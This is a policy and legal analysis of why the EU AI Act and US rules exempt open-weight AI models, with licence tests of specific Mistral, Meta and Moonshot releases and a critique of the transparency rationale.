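# Why regulators exempt open AI models, and where the reasoning breaks down

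## What open models are and which rules they are exempt from

An open AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have all published open models. Other developers, such as Anthropic, keep their strongest models closed, which means customers can use them only over the internet, on servers the developer controls. Over the past few years, lawmakers in the European Union and officials in the United States have written rules for AI developers. Several of those rules exempt open models from one or more legal duties that apply to closed models.

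Such an exemption covers very different models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, counts more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models. Among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but a gap that wide means "open model" covers both small programs that run on a phone and systems not far behind the best closed ones.

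### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text or images and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's outputs, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Training a leading model requires a data centre, but the finished model can be copied by downloading the file. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick.

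Anyone with a copy of an open model can run it without an account and without the developer seeing what they type. They can also change it, share it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it or goes out of business. With a closed model, the customer sends each request to the developer's servers. The developer can log the request, refuse it, ban the customer, or quickly fix a fault for every user.

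The developer of a closed model can also switch it off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The developer of a published model cannot do this, as even the strongest supporters of open models accept. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies joined, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

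Most people who change a model fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the hospital's style. The result is a derivative model, and the hospital is a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer who has made a new version. Merging two models or compressing one also produces a derivative.

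Fine-tuning matters for regulation because it can also undo safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the model, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. They place others around it, such as a filter that checks each request before it reaches the model. A filter on the developer's servers is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model at home can leave it out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but Özcan and colleagues point out that users can remove them through fine-tuning at little cost, and sometimes weaken them by accident while training the model for something harmless.

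### The dispute over "open source"

Models differ in how much their developers publish. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer also publishes the training data, training code and documentation. Someone with only the weights can run and alter the model, but cannot see its training data or rebuild it from scratch.

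Companies often call all of these "open source" as long as the weights are available, and many people object. In ordinary software, the term has a settled meaning: the licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the source code, which is the code programmers write and edit. A model has no single counterpart to source code. It has training code, training data and weights, and people disagree about which of these a developer must release to call the model open source. The research group EleutherAI, which first applied the term to a large model of this kind, published all three with its GPT-NeoX-20B (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026, *Open AI in the Wild*). Later developers continued to use the term but published less.

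The Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose definition of open-source software is the standard one, began work on a definition of open-source AI in 2022 and released it on 28 October 2024. According to *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026), an open-source AI system must give everyone the freedom to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself.

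That omission drew most of the criticism. Some critics argued that data is part of the source of an AI system, so a system with secret data cannot be open. Others proposed two grades of open-source AI, one with open data and one without. Kazeeva raises the legal concern that terms like "sufficiently detailed" and "substantially equivalent" are so vague that a developer could disclose very little and still claim to comply.

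The OSI gave legal reasons for not requiring developers to publish all their training data. Copyright and privacy law differ from country to country, and a developer who may lawfully train on a text may have no right to republish it. Requiring open data would also exclude open-source AI from fields such as health care, where nobody can publish the records. So the definition requires developers to list the public data and where to find it, say where others can obtain any other available data (for a fee, if necessary), and describe whatever they cannot share. The legal reasons for withholding data are fair, but outsiders still cannot check what the withheld data contained.

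Users also disagree about what counts as open. Lee and colleagues studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines, and coded 134 posts and their comments in detail. They found two groups of purists. One demanded everything needed to rebuild a model. The other started from software licences, which have never required every asset in a program to be open, only that users be free to substitute their own. Pragmatists disagreed with both groups and valued any release they could use, so downloadable weights were often enough for them. That standard makes sense for a person who wants a private assistant on a home computer and would gain little from a list of training documents, but it doesn't meet the needs of a regulator who has to know what went into the model.

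A developer can publish a model's weights and still forbid some uses in the licence. Such a licence fails the OSI's test, which requires a licence to allow use for any purpose, and it may not prevent the uses it forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although Meta's licence prohibits it.

So a law that uses the word "open" has to list what openness requires. The EU AI Act's list is shorter than the OSI's. It includes a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and public weights along with information on the model's architecture and usage. As Kazeeva notes, the Act does not require the training code or the data information that the OSI requires. A model can therefore count as open source under European law without meeting the definition adopted by the OSI, the open-source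 community's own standards body.

### Where the exemptions came from

The European exemptions grew out of product law. EU product rules generally apply when someone makes a product available on the market, which means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A volunteer who posts code on a public website is usually not engaged in a commercial activity, and legislators did not want to treat volunteers like manufacturers.

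Two EU laws of 2024 apply this thinking to software. The revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a similar exemption and places lighter duties on "stewards", the foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects over the long term. Under both laws, a company that builds a free component into a product it sells remains responsible for that product. Exempting volunteers was tolerable partly because a business that used their software in its products would often be responsible instead.

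The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not deal with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its amendments, general-purpose models had become a central concern. Parliament called them "foundation models" and added duties for their developers.

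Parliament's text also contained an open-source exemption that borrowed directly from product law. Under one recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law), putting free AI components on an open repository should not count as placing them on the market. But the binding article excluded foundation models from the exemption, so a programmer who shared a large language model would have carried the full set of duties.

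Developers of open models objected. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a position paper from the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, shows what one of them wanted in 2023. Its complaint was that the draft treated a powerful new base model and a hobbyist's fine-tuned improvement of an existing one identically. A corporation with a compliance department could cope with that, the company argued, but the independent researchers who shared thousands of models could not. It proposed amendments in three steps:

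- Narrow the definition of a foundation model, so that weather models or content filters would fall outside it.
- Treat an open model as being on the market only if the developer released it in the course of a commercial activity. Authorities could judge this from the circumstances, including contracts with other firms and any financial interest in the release.
- Reserve the heavy duties for models that someone deploys, or intends for use, in a high-risk AI system. Other open models on the market would have to follow only a set of general principles.

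Stability AI had an interest in the outcome because it published open models, but its proposals would still have left commercial releases subject to the law. The company came close to asking Parliament to apply the ordinary logic of product law to models as well as tools.

The negotiators took a different approach in the agreement that Parliament and Council reached on 9 December 2023, which gave open general-purpose models partial relief from the Act's duties but withdrew it from the most capable ones. Whether a model gets this relief depends mainly on its licence, what its provider publishes, and how capable it is. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free. Kazeeva blames the late arrival of the open-source provisions for their loose wording, including the lack of any definition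 of a system "released under free and open-source licences". That seems right for the relief given to models, but the broader idea of an open-source exemption was at least six months older, as the June text shows.

A separate precedent came from American export law, which generally does not control "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, created a licence requirement for the weights of advanced AI models. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the rule, the agency reasoned that the economic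 and social benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks".

The same rule had a second, less obvious exemption for closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the 10^26 threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that every strong open release would free some closed models from control.

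The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the control on weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's exemption is still worth studying because it is one of the few for which the government gave an explicit reason.

### Five exemptions side by side

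The newest exemption is in the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews advanced models before release. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders rely on accounts from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites attendees who said that it covers only closed models and provides for a 30-day review.

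Accounts differ on whether the exemption is limited to models made by US companies. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes it that way. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports no such limit, and observes that the exemption would seem to cover the Chinese open-weight releases that worry Washington most. The exemption may also change, because Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told industry in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

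The table compares this exemption with the other four. In the AI Act's row, "systemic-risk model" means a general-purpose model in the most capable class. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and the Commission can designate others.

| Rule | Duty lifted | Who benefits | Where the exemption stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation for authorities and for firms that build on the model; an EU representative for foreign providers | Providers who use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and basic information | At systemic-risk models |
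| US pre-release testing framework, August 2026 (voluntary) | 30-day government review before release | Developers of open models, perhaps only American ones | No capability limit reported |
| US export control on weights, January 2025 (removed November 2026) | Export licence for models above 10^26 operations | Anyone who publishes weights; owners of closed models weaker than the best open one | No upper limit for published weights |
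| EU Product Liability Directive (for products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Liability without fault for defective software | Developers of free software outside commercial activity | At commercial supply |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for digital products | Developers of free software outside commercial activity; stewards, in part | At commercial supply |

These rules classify developers quite differently. Suppose a large company gives away its model's weights to attract customers to its paid cloud services. It would pass the test in the American export rule because the weights are public. It could well fail the Product Liability Directive's test because the release serves its business. Under the AI Act, the result would depend on the licence, what else the company published and the model's capability.

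### Three reasons and four questions

Supporters give three reasons for these exemptions. The first is transparency, since a developer who publishes the weights and basic information about a model has already disclosed much of what a documentation duty would require. The second is research and innovation, since people who can freely use and modify a model will study it, improve it and build businesses on it, and legal duties would discourage developers from sharing. The third is that nobody controls a model after release, so it makes no sense to impose duties that only a controlling provider could carry out.

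The first two reasons appear in Recital 102 of the EU AI Act. It says that openly licensed software and data contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and it treats models as highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. The recital does not mention loss of control, which is also an awkward reason for leniency because Microsoft and its co-signatories, who favour open weights, list it among the risks.

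Someone who has to judge an exemption, or write one, can test it with four questions.

1. Which duty does it lift? "Open models are exempt" is too vague to assess. The AI Act, for instance, relieves open models of technical documentation but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Duties also differ in what they demand of a developer. Writing documentation takes knowledge of the model, while withdrawing a faulty version takes control over every copy.

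2. For what reason? The reason has to fit the particular duty. Take the American testing framework. Before release, the developer holds the only copies of the weights and controls them as fully as any closed developer does, so the lack of a controlling provider cannot justify skipping a test at that stage. Published weights cannot stand in for the test either, because nobody has published them yet. If the exclusion has a justification, it must lie in research and innovation, or in something outside the three reasons, such as competition with China.

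3. Who still answers for harm? In product law, a business that sells a product containing free software answers for the product. When a person downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and runs it at home, there may be no such business, and the person who did it may be impossible to find.

4. When does it end? An exemption can stop at a level of capability, at a commercial release, on a fixed date, or never. The choice is harder for models than for most products, because a regulator who withdraws an exemption after the weights are out can change the rules for the next model but cannot recall the copies of this one.

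## Deciding whether a release qualifies under the EU rules

The EU AI Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, so an assessor first has to work out which applies. A model is the file of weights. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot app or a program that ranks job applicants, and usually combines a model with an interface and other software. When a developer posts weights on Hugging Face, the rules for models apply. If a company then builds those weights into a recruitment tool, the tool has to meet the rules for systems as well.

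### The exemption for systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, with three exceptions summarised in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. These are high-risk systems (such as those used in hiring), practices that Article 5 prohibits, and systems that fall under Article 50. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. Most chatbots and image generators are therefore subject to the Act whatever their licence. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, fairly calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". An open-source spam filter does qualify, but the Act places almost no obligations on spam filters under any licence.

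The exemption narrowed further in 2026, although its wording did not change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law amending the AI Act, added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both take effect on 2 December 2026 and apply to open-source systems, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

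A developer breaks the new rules by releasing a system intended for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. If people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The law's recitals mention open-source releases as an example. This is one of the few places where EU law openly adjusts a safety duty because a developer cannot recall a published copy.

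### The exemption for models

The exemption for general-purpose models, which matters more in practice, is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). It lifts three of their providers' five basic duties.

| Duty | What the provider must do | For a qualifying open model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Keep records of training, testing and evaluation, and give them to authorities on request | Lifted |
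| Information for downstream firms, Article 53(1)(b) | Explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that want to build it into their systems | Lifted |
| Authorised representative, Article 54 | If based outside the EU, appoint someone inside it whom authorities can contact | Lifted |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of data mining | Stays |
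| Training summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the training content, using an official template | Stays |

The last two duties remain because an open licence does not reveal what data went into a model or whether the developer respected copyright, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the exemption. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these duties and will follow its own interpretation when it does.

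The 2026 Omnibus did not change the exemption for models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to Article 53(2), and the Omnibus did not amend Article 54 either. It did change Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Article 25(4) now lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide, and authorities can fine firms that break the rule. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but Recital 89 confirms that this exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

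A developer who owes downstream firms nothing under Article 53 might still owe information to a firm that builds its model into a hiring tool. This duty seems hard to apply to someone who posts weights for strangers to download, since there is nobody to sign an agreement with. The text also leaves open whether posting a file counts as supplying it. The question is not yet urgent, because the high-risk rules start to apply only in December 2027.

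### Checks before the licence

The first check, before the licence test, is whether the model is a general-purpose model. The European Commission presumes that it is if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold. Its developer has none of the five duties and so needs no exemption.

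The assessor then has to determine who, if anyone, has placed the model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the site that hosts it. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider only if they use a great deal of computing power relative to the original training.

Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the exemption under any licence, so their providers can skip the rest of the test.

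### What the licence must allow

Article 53(2) requires a licence that gives people four rights. If any one is missing, the provider loses the whole exemption. The guidelines explain the four rights as follows.

- **Access.** Anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users for security reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
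- **Use.** The provider will not charge for use or rely on its intellectual property to restrict it.
- **Modification.** Anyone can change the model without paying or meeting other conditions.
- **Distribution.** Anyone can pass on the model or a modified version, subject to light conditions such as crediting the authors.

A licence can also require people who distribute modified versions to use the same or comparable terms, a condition known as share-alike or copyleft. A licence that lets people keep their modifications proprietary qualifies too, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* notes.

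The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- It allows only non-commercial or research use.
- It forbids people to distribute the model or parts of it.
- It restricts use above a certain scale, for instance by requiring an extra licence once a product has too many monthly users.
- It requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Safety terms are harder to judge. In one paragraph the guidelines rule out any restriction on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms. Four paragraphs later they allow restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate, rest on objective criteria and do not unfairly target particular groups of users. The second passage is presumably an exception to the first, although the drafting could be clearer.

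A licence that bans using the model to build weapons should still qualify, but one that bans using its outputs to train a competing model should not, because that ban protects the developer's business and has little to do with public safety. Many company licences include long acceptable-use policies that mix both kinds of term. An assessor has to read every term, because even one commercial restriction among twenty reasonable safety rules limits the right to use the model. The exception for safety restrictions makes the Act's test looser than the Open Source Initiative's, which allows no limits on use.

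### When a provider is making money from the model

The condition about money comes from Recital 103, not Article 53(2). The recital denies the exemption to AI components that are sold "or otherwise monetised, including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, that would exclude nearly every company that publishes a model, because nearly all of them sell a related service.

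The guidelines interpret this much more narrowly, based on whether people can get and use the model without paying. A provider monetises the model if it offers free use to academics but charges businesses, or if users have to buy support or training to get access. It also does so if the model will not work without a paid service, or if it hosts the model only on its own site and charges for entry or shows advertisements there. Selling optional support, extra tools or a premium version does not count, as long as the free version remains fully usable. Posting a model on an open repository does not count either, according to the recital itself.

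Under the guidelines, the large company from the previous section can still qualify for the AI Act's exemption even though it gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid cloud services. This is a generous reading of the recital, and a court could disagree.

The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital lets a developer use personal data to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The guidelines allow only security uses, and only if the developer makes no commercial gain. Suppose a company's download form asks for a name, employer and e-mail address before giving access to the weights. The company can keep the exemption if it uses the answers only to screen out dangerous users. If its sales team gets the list, the company has monetised the model even though nobody paid for it.

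Transactions between microenterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than ten staff) do not count as monetisation.

### What the provider must publish

The provider must make public the model's weights and other parameters, information about its architecture, and information about its usage. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what a firm needs to build it into a product. All of it must be clear and specific enough for people to use, modify and distribute the model. A well-written model card (the descriptive page that usually accompanies a release) could contain most of this.

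The list is short compared with the documentation it replaces. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, technical documentation for authorities covers the training process, the data used for training and testing, computing resources and energy consumption. A provider can qualify for the exemption without publishing any of this except the summary of training content, which every provider must publish. Passing the legal test does not show whether access to the weights makes up for the missing documentation.

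### Four releases put to the test

Mistral published Ministral 3 8B in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose without paying. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The guidelines accept attribution terms like these, so the licence grants all four required rights.

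Mistral also sells access to its models over the internet, but people can download the weights without buying it. With about eight billion weights, the model is far too small to approach the systemic-risk level. It qualifies if the published information covers the architecture, capabilities and limitations. Mistral still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The result would be the same under the MIT licence.

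Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025 under its community licence and called them open source. The licence lets most people use and modify the models for free. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the models came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the clause still disqualifies Llama 4 under the Commission's guidelines, which list a user-number threshold that triggers an extra licence as an example of a disqualifying term.

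The models also fail because Meta's acceptable-use policy withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based there. All the released Llama 4 models are multimodal. The EU exemption depends on everyone having the right to use the model, so a licence with this restriction can hardly qualify.

Meta might reply that it never placed the models on the EU market, but this argument looks weak. Under the guidelines, if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. Meta's exclusion is incomplete because its policy still lets Europeans use products that others have built with Llama 4. If the argument fails, Meta owes all five duties and has until 2 August 2027 to comply, the deadline that the European Commission's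 *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives for models on the market before August 2025.

Mistral released Ministral 8B in October 2024 under the Mistral Research License. Anyone can download the weights and change them, but only for non-commercial research. A business needs a different licence from Mistral to use the model in a product. The Commission's guidelines list research-only terms as disqualifying, so the model fails on the right of use. If Mistral charges for the commercial licence, the model also fails the monetisation test, because free academic use alongside paid commercial use is the first scenario in the Commission's list.

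Mistral will have to provide full technical documentation for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 model of about the same size, solely because their licences differ. The older model is no more dangerous than the newer one, and Mistral is no more secretive about it.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under a modified MIT licence that adds one condition. A commercial product that uses the model must prominently display the model's name in its interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

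This case is harder because two parts of the guidelines support different answers. The clause sets a condition on use that applies above a certain number of users, which resembles the third disqualifying term, but the condition is attribution, which the guidelines allow. The second reading seems better. The Commission's example of a forbidden threshold forces a company to obtain another licence, whereas a large company using Kimi K2.5 doesn't have to ask Moonshot for anything or pay it. Still, the Commission could decide that the clause goes too far, because it requires a prominent label on a product's screen, while most licences require only a discreet copyright notice.

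The model also has to stay below the systemic-risk level, which the Act presumes a model has reached when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights active at any one time, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights and about 30 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the threshold. This leaves out the later stages of training, but the model probably qualifies.

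Moonshot would then not need a representative in the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a training summary, but the authorities would have nobody inside the EU to contact if either was missing. Moonshot could remove the doubt about its licence by dropping the extra clause. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the plain MIT licence in January 2025.

### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a product as open but withholds much of what openness is supposed to provide. The complaint is usually about marketing, but under the AI Act open-washing can also save a company legal work, because a release that meets the formal conditions is exempt from three duties even if outsiders learn very little from it.

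The guidelines deal well with false labels. Meta would not get the exemption just by calling Llama 4 open source, because the exemption depends on what the licence permits. A model also doesn't qualify if the company requires a subscription or collects customers' data in place of a fee.

The conditions for the exemption do little to prevent thin disclosure. A company can meet them by publishing its weights under Apache 2.0 with a brief but adequate model card, without disclosing how it filtered its data or which safety tests the model failed. Because the exemption also lifts the duty to keep technical documentation, the company may never record these things in a form that an authority could use. The European Commission can still request information from the provider or evaluate the model itself, but it would have to know that something was worth investigating. The requirement that published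 information be clear and specific doesn't help much, because its purpose is to let people run and modify the model, which they can do without knowing which tests it failed.

A model's size can also limit who benefits from its openness. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, so even a compressed copy takes up hundreds of gigabytes and needs expensive hardware to run. Most firms that want a model like that will rent access from the developer or a cloud company. They have the legal right to download and modify it, but in practice they use it much as they would a closed model. The guidelines rule out the exemption on access grounds only when the provider's own paid platform is the sole source of the model, so a copy on Hugging Face is enough to meet that condition. The provider need not be acting in bad faith, since large models are expensive to run whoever publishes them, but it can get the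 exemption even when few of its customers benefit from the model being open.

The guidelines allow a company to publish a modest model to attract attention while selling its best one as a closed premium version. The exemption applies to each model separately, so the provider still has all the ordinary duties for the closed model, because its weights are not public.

The biggest weakness is probably that providers judge their own releases. Article 53 does not require a provider to apply for the exemption, or even to tell anyone it is relying on it. A company that presents a commercial restriction as a safety term can therefore keep treating itself as exempt until the Commission asks for documentation or a firm that uses the model complains. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives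 companies with doubtful licences a reason to keep the records anyway. A careful assessor would ask for a dated note from the time of release. The note would name the licence, explain any restrictions in it and list what the company published, and a provider that really qualifies could write it in an afternoon.

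## Testing whether published weights make a model transparent

European lawmakers tied the transparency argument to particular duties more closely than the other reasons for exempting open models. It comes from Recital 102 of the EU AI Act, and the European Commission relies on it in paragraph 74 of its guidelines to explain the exemption. The argument has three steps:

1. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information on architecture and usage, has made the model highly transparent.
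2. The Act's documentation duties exist to make models transparent.
3. Those duties are therefore redundant for such a model, and the law can lift them.

Under the recital, these models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". Lawmakers asked readers to treat the models as transparent without giving evidence that they are.

Even a sound version of this argument would justify lifting only duties to provide information, and the Commission accepts this limit. Transparency cannot excuse a developer from testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents. The Act does not waive these duties for open models, because they apply to developers of systemic-risk models, which cannot qualify for the exemption.

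The exemption goes further than the transparency argument in one respect, because it also frees foreign providers from having to appoint a representative in the EU. Publishing weights doesn't give the authorities anyone to contact, so this relief needs another justification, presumably research and innovation.

The documents are redundant if those who need them could do their work with the published files alone. Recital 101 mentions firms that build on a model, which have to understand it well enough to use it in their products and meet their own legal obligations. The European Commission's (2025) voluntary Code of Practice for providers adds the authorities, which need the information to carry out their tasks under the Act.

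### Comparing the required documents with the published files

The table compares what Annex XI of the Act requires in the technical documentation with what an outsider can learn from a release that meets the exemption's conditions. The last row comes from Article 53(1)(a), which requires every non-exempt provider to record evaluation results. Under the annex, only providers of systemic-risk models must describe in detail their evaluation methods and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

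| What the documentation covers | Can an outsider learn it from the release? |
|---|---|
| Architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output | Yes, by opening the files and running the model |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a product | Yes, because the provider must publish them to qualify |
| Licence, release date, use policies, intended tasks | Usually, from the page that accompanies the weights |
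| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | No |
| Data: type, origin, quantity, selection, cleaning, checks for bias | No, except for what the public training summary covers |
| Training compute and training time | No, although an outsider can estimate compute if the developer discloses the amount of data |
| Energy consumption | No, although an outsider who knows the compute can estimate it |
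| Results of the developer's evaluations | No, although outsiders can run their own tests |

The published files cover what the model is and how to run it, but leave out nearly everything about how the developer made it. Training changes the weights repeatedly, and the file contains only their final values, with no log of the data or the failed attempts. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it memorised, which proves that those passages were in the training data. But a model can learn from a text without repeating it, so this method cannot produce a complete list of sources.

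For example, anyone can count the weights of Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model from the previous section. But estimating its training compute also required the number of training tokens, which had to come from Moonshot.

Published weights allow outsiders to test how a model behaves, but not to find out what its developer learned while making it. A firm that wants to build a recruitment tool can give an open model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and measure whether the model favours men. It cannot find out from the weights whether the developer noticed the same bias before release, tried to correct it and gave up.

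The argument works much better for the information that providers owe to downstream firms, which is listed in Annex XII. A firm can find almost all of it in the files or in the usage information that an exempt provider has to publish. The main exception is the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. A firm building a spam filter can probably manage without those details, but the maker of the recruitment tool would want them because they would help explain any bias found in the tests.

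The documentation burden is also lighter than the list suggests, because Annex XI requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A small developer could already write less than a large one without an exemption.

### The gap that lawmakers conceded

Lawmakers acknowledged part of this problem in Recital 104, writing that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. Developers of open models must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

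This concession is hard to reconcile with Recital 102, because a model can't be highly transparent in every sense if its release may reveal little about its data. The two recitals are consistent only if Recital 102 is about the finished model and not about how the developer made it. But then the concession should extend further. An open release doesn't necessarily reveal the training methods, compute, energy use or evaluation results either, yet the Act lifts the duty to record all of these. Neither recital explains why the Act treats them differently from the data. The Act may have kept the two remaining duties because both help copyright owners enforce their rights.

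The training summary doesn't fully replace the missing records on data. It describes the content used for training, but Annex XI also covers how the developer selected and cleaned the data and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. An authority investigating a discriminatory model would probably want those details most.

### What open developers disclose in practice

The gap might matter little if open developers usually published more than the law requires. The best evidence on large companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Companies earned a point for each type of information they disclosed about their main model and their own practices. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator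 independently and agreed 89% of the time.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. The five open developers averaged roughly 50 and the eight closed ones roughly 35, but IBM, with 95, and AI21 Labs, with 66, account for that lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed group. The researchers describe these three as among the most influential open developers, so their practices affect many more users than those of IBM and AI21 Labs.

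Breaking the scores down by subject makes the difference clearer. The table gives each group's average share of the available points, calculated from the company scores that Wan and colleagues report.

| Subject | IBM and AI21 Labs (open) | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (open) | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| How the developer acquired data | 96% | 22% | 18% |
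| Size and make-up of the data | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Compute, energy and environmental impact | 61% | 26% | 17% |
| Risks and risk testing | 80% | 13% | 28% |
| Safety measures in the model | 70% | 7% | 40% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclosed far more than the closed developers about basic facts such as size and architecture, most of which anyone could learn from the weights. They disclosed slightly more about data and compute, and less about risks and safety measures. One of the five indicators for safety measures concerns protecting weights from theft, which matters little to a company that publishes its weights, but the gap is too wide for that one indicator to explain.

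Only four of the 13 companies, two open and two closed, tested their model for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Writer, a closed developer, and IBM, an open one, both earned every point on compute. AI21 Labs published the weights of both its 2024 and 2025 models but reported training compute and energy use only for the 2024 model. These cases suggest that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it. In its summary of the index, Stanford University (2025) also distinguishes openness from transparency, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

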